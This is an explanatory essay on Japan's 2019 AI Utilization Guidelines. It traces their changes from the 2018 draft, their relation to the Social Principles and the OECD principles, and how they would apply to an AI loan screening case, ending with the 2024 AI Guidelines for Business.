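One commenter objected to the title, arguing that some documents called guidelines end up working as standards, and that companies might hold back from AI or spend more on compliance if they mistook this one for a standard. The Conference kept the title but added a subtitle meaning "a practical reference for AI utilization".

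### The Social Principles and the OECD

By then the Conference's text was part of a larger scheme. On 29 March 2019 the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (人間中心のAI社会原則), after ten months of work by a council that Sudoh chaired in its final form. The seven principles are human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. They are meant for society as a whole, especially legislative and administrative bodies. The government expected developers and businesses to write and follow their own principles, consistent with these seven.

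The Conference offered the 2019 Guidelines as a reference for companies doing this. It expected each user to select, from the ten principles, those relevant to its field and purpose, then decide for itself what measures to take and how far to go. This is close to the "meta-guideline" that the Conference had considered in 2018, except that individual companies, as well as whole sectors, now adapt the guidance.

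The obvious weakness is that a bank could choose badly. A commenter asked the Conference to specify when fairness, accountability and transparency become almost obligatory, and the Conference replied that it should first gather concrete cases.

The OECD's principles came after the government's and before the Conference's. On 22 May 2019, the OECD's 36 member countries and six partners adopted a recommendation with five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness and safety; and accountability. The G20, chaired by Japan, drew on them for its own AI principles in June.

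The Conference credited Japan with a major contribution to the OECD text, and there is good evidence that Japan took part. Sudoh and Hirano sat on the OECD's expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the Japanese experts presented the Social Principles, the 2017 developer guidelines and the 2018 draft there. The study group also discussed the experts' draft with OECD officials in Tokyo on 1 February 2019. The evidence that Japan influenced the wording is weaker, because the Conference was describing its own achievement and inferred much of it from agreement between the texts, when 2019 documents on this subject tend to agree anyway.

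### What changed in the principles

All ten principles kept their names, and eight kept essentially the same wording. These were the main changes:

| Subject | 2018 draft | 2019 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Avoid unfair discrimination against individuals | Also heed possible bias in judgements, and protect groups as well as individuals |
| Accountability | For AI service providers and business users; no definition | For all users; a footnote gives a definition that includes compensation |
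| People affected by others' AI | Indirect users and third parties | Third parties only |
| Points under the principles | 30 | 27 |
| Profiling | Under privacy | Under human dignity and individual autonomy |
| Public administration | No point of its own | A point under transparency |

The words "and groups" were a very late addition. In the Conference's second *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), which it revised after the consultation, the principle still covered only individuals, and none of the 67 comments asked for the change. The addition matters because some discrimination is visible only in aggregate. A bank may have a plausible reason for every refusal and still turn down far more of one group's creditworthy applicants than another's.

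In the early draft, the accountability principle addressed only providers and business users. By the time of the consultation it covered all users, and a commenter asked the Conference to change it back. The Conference declined because it thought consumers should also be accountable as far as their knowledge and ability allow.

In the final definition, an accountable user can make clear who is responsible, explain the legitimate meaning of a judgement and the reasons for it, and compensate people where necessary. The aim is for the people affected to understand the judgement. A commenter had suggested the part about who is responsible. The English translation in the Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) garbles this part. There, the measures come "after clarifying with the person responsible", which wrongly suggests that the user only has to check with someone.

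Another commenter warned that readers would take the Japanese loanword for accountability to mean only explanation, and wanted the definition in the main text. The Conference agreed about the meaning but left the definition in a footnote. It also declined a request to delete compensation from the annex's lists of responses to accidents and security breaches. The commenter had argued that law and contract settle such liability, and the Conference answered that it had only given examples. The phrase "where necessary" therefore still leaves other rules to determine when a bank should pay.

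The Conference dropped the category of indirect users because it saw no need to list separate matters for them. Under the 2019 Guidelines, a third party is anyone whose rights or interests are affected by AI that someone else uses. The 2018 draft left it unclear whether a loan applicant whom the bank refused had "received a service". The new definition makes the shop owner who applies for a loan a third party whether or not the bank lends.

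When a commenter asked for guidance addressed to third parties, the Conference replied that it would have no recipients, since it was unclear who the third parties were and when they should heed it. This reasoning is fair for a pedestrian who encounters a driverless car, but less convincing for a loan applicant, who fills in a form and knows when the bank is about to assess it.

In 2018 the Conference asked businesses that profile people to consider "the privacy, etc." of the person concerned. When it moved profiling to the principle on dignity in 2019, it asked them instead to consider the disadvantages that person may suffer. A bank can keep a shop owner's data confidential and still draw a false conclusion from them. The Conference lists several such harms in the annex to the Guidelines: a profile may be wrong, may undervalue someone by using only a few characteristics, or may count against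 a person because of traits shared with a group. A footnote mentions the right in European data protection law not to be subject to a final decision made by automated processing alone, but the Conference did not propose the same right for Japan.

Under the same principle, the 2018 draft left open whether users could reasonably watch for manipulation by AI that steers their decisions or emotions. The 2019 Guidelines give providers and business users the job of taking measures against it, such as warnings, while consumers are expected only to be aware of the risk.

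The Guidelines added a point on public administration, under which agencies should make AI judgements explainable, in keeping with the rule of law and due process. One suggestion in the annex is that an agency should limit by contract what its supplier may keep secret. The Conference recommended this only to public bodies, though a bank could do the same when buying a scoring system.

### What the Conference added

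The Guidelines have the statement of purpose that the 2018 draft lacked: to promote the use of AI by increasing its benefits, restraining its risks and building trust. Seven basic philosophies follow:

- a human-centred society
- respect for diversity, and inclusion
- a sustainable society
- a proper balance of benefits and risks
- roles that match each party's expected ability and knowledge
- international sharing of non-binding guidance and good practice
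- constant review of the Guidelines

The number of points fell from 30 to 27. The Conference turned some of the 2018 points into philosophies and added new points. One commenter asked whether balancing benefits and risks meant tolerating some violation of rights. The Conference replied that obeying the law comes first.

The commentary probably matters more to a company than the philosophies do. In it, the Conference turned the tentative points of 2018 into expectations for providers, business users and data providers. For consumers, it uses the softer word "desirable" (望ましい) and marks the advice as reference material.

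The Conference also divided the use of AI into phases. For users who operate a system themselves, which includes training it, the phases are planning, building the AI, implementing it in a system, deployment, and operation. For those who only use a system, the phases are before use and during use. Tables show which of the 27 points matter in each phase.

The tables are useful as a checklist but have some odd gaps. They have no column for planning, even though that is when a bank decides what the system is for. Explainability is marked only under building, presumably because a bank has to choose an explainable model before training it. Explaining a refusal later comes under accountability, which is marked in every column.

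The last addition is a chart of trade-offs. In the Conference's English version, stronger privacy protection can reduce accuracy by making informative data harder to obtain. Removing bias can also reduce accuracy, and making a system explainable can both reduce accuracy and raise costs. Representative training data may require more personal information, and keeping fuller logs adds expense and raises security concerns. The chart was progress, since the Conference had refused to rank the principles in 2018, but its arrows have no weights. When a commenter asked for a method of balancing fairness against accuracy, the Conference left it for later.

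### The loan application under the 2019 text

Suppose first that the bank operates its own screening system, as the table for businesses assumes. While building the system, it should check the training data for representativeness and bias, as in 2018, and fix an accuracy standard in advance, so that it knows when to retrain. It also has to decide what fairness means, and for this the Conference offers several criteria in the annex:

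- Unawareness: the bank removes a sensitive attribute, such as sex, from the data.
- Demographic parity: the system approves the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: the system makes errors at the same rates in each group.
- Individual fairness: applicants who are alike, apart from sensitive attributes, get the same or similar results.

Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Suppose 90 of every 100 applicants in group A would repay, against 80 in group B. In both groups the system approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds. It then approves 81 + 2 = 83 applicants in group A and 72 + 4 = 76 in group B, which violates demographic parity. As long as repayment rates differ, the bank can satisfy both criteria only if its system approves applicants who would repay and applicants who would not at the same rate.

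The Conference noted that fairness criteria differ but did not say which suits lending. Its hiring example of equalized odds is also wrong. The example compares the system's predicted hiring pattern for men and women with the pattern in the real data, so a firm that had always rejected too many women could pass by continuing to do so.

The bank should choose at this stage how it will explain results. It can use a model that people can understand, or keep an opaque one and add a technique that shows which features most affected a particular result. The Conference left this choice open, as it had in 2018.

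During implementation and deployment, the bank should set up its logs and tell people about the system. The Conference lists what to consider about logs, including how long to keep them and how much to disclose, but sets no retention period. Its advice on notice is firmer than in 2018, when a bank could "notify or announce" its policy on AI. Under the 2019 Guidelines, if the AI's judgement directly affects third parties, the bank should publish a policy and answer enquiries about it. If the effect on their rights or interests may be serious, as with a business loan, the bank should notify them actively.

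The system then scores the shop owner, and the bank must decide whether a loan officer should look at the result. The Conference added a fifth consideration to the four from 2018, how much protection the matter deserves, and contrasted individual applications from people with bulk applications by AI. Under fairness, it also named situations that may call for a person's judgement: the future is hard to predict statistically, the decision needs a convincing reason, or the data make discrimination likely. All of these could apply to a small shop. The case for human review is therefore stronger than in 2018, though the bank still decides whether to use it.

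The Conference also recognized that a loan officer may become unable to disagree with the AI. It suggested deciding beforehand which items the officer must judge, using explanations from the system. The bank might also run a second AI as a check, or alter the inputs slightly to see how the score changes.

Under a footnote on notice, the bank does not necessarily have to publish its policy if a person in substance makes the final decision, although the Conference would still like it to. This makes some sense, since the shop owner can then ask the loan officer for reasons. But an outsider can hardly tell whether the officer made the decision or just signed off on the machine's answer, and a bank that wants to disclose less has a reason to overstate its officers' role.

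If the bank refuses the loan, the shop owner still cannot demand anything under the 2019 Guidelines, but can expect more than under the 2018 draft: notice that AI was involved, reasons for the judgement, someone identifiable who is responsible, and compensation where necessary.

The Conference expects less of the bank if the bank only uses the system and leaves the training to its supplier, as in the Conference's 2018 loan illustration. The Conference accepted that such business users may be unable to take the same care as those who operate their systems, and expects them instead to ask the developer or provider promptly for suitable measures. The explanation the shop owner gets may therefore depend on how quickly the supplier responds and whether the bank understands the answer.

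Two commenters gave the Conference a chance to settle the lending case. One wanted worked examples for lending, hiring, targeted advertising and chatbots, because the existing ones were too abstract for the public. The other proposed concrete tests for human review, such as whether the user would lose money or whether the AI affects the answer to an application. The second test would have covered the shop owner. The Conference told both that it would be better to work from shared cases later. The model cases in its English overview are a self-driving car and a system that judges from images whether someone may commit a crime.

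### From the Guidelines to the AI Guidelines for Business

Companies were already writing AI principles when the Guidelines came out. The Conference mentioned this in a footnote, along with cases in which a firm had drawn up an internal policy on handling AI and had its ethics committee approve a project. These examples show demand for a reference like the Guidelines, but they predate the final text, so they are not evidence that it changed anyone's conduct.

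The kind of consumer handbook that the Conference had considered in 2018 came from the Consumer Affairs Agency instead. A working group of the agency discussed how to help people understand what AI can and cannot do, which led to the *AI利活用ハンドブック* (2020), or "AI Utilization Handbook". It has checkpoints for four kinds of service, including AI loan screening, the example that the commenter had asked the Conference for a year earlier.

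The Guidelines remained a separate document for less than five years. In May 2023 the government's AI Strategy Council called for both "guardrails" against AI's risks and efforts to promote its use, as 飯野 (2024) recounts in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a slide deck from the economy ministry. The communications and economy ministries then merged and updated the 2017 developer guidelines, the 2019 Guidelines, and the economy ministry's 2022 guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. According to the two ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), they consulted the public from 20 January to 19 February 2024 and published version 1.0 of the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April.

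The Conference and a study group from the economy ministry took part in the drafting. The merged document again covered both developers and users, seven years after the Conference had begun with developers alone. It also suits the bank's supplier, which is both a developer and an AI service provider and previously had to read two sets of guidelines side by side. The ministries planned to update the document as needed.
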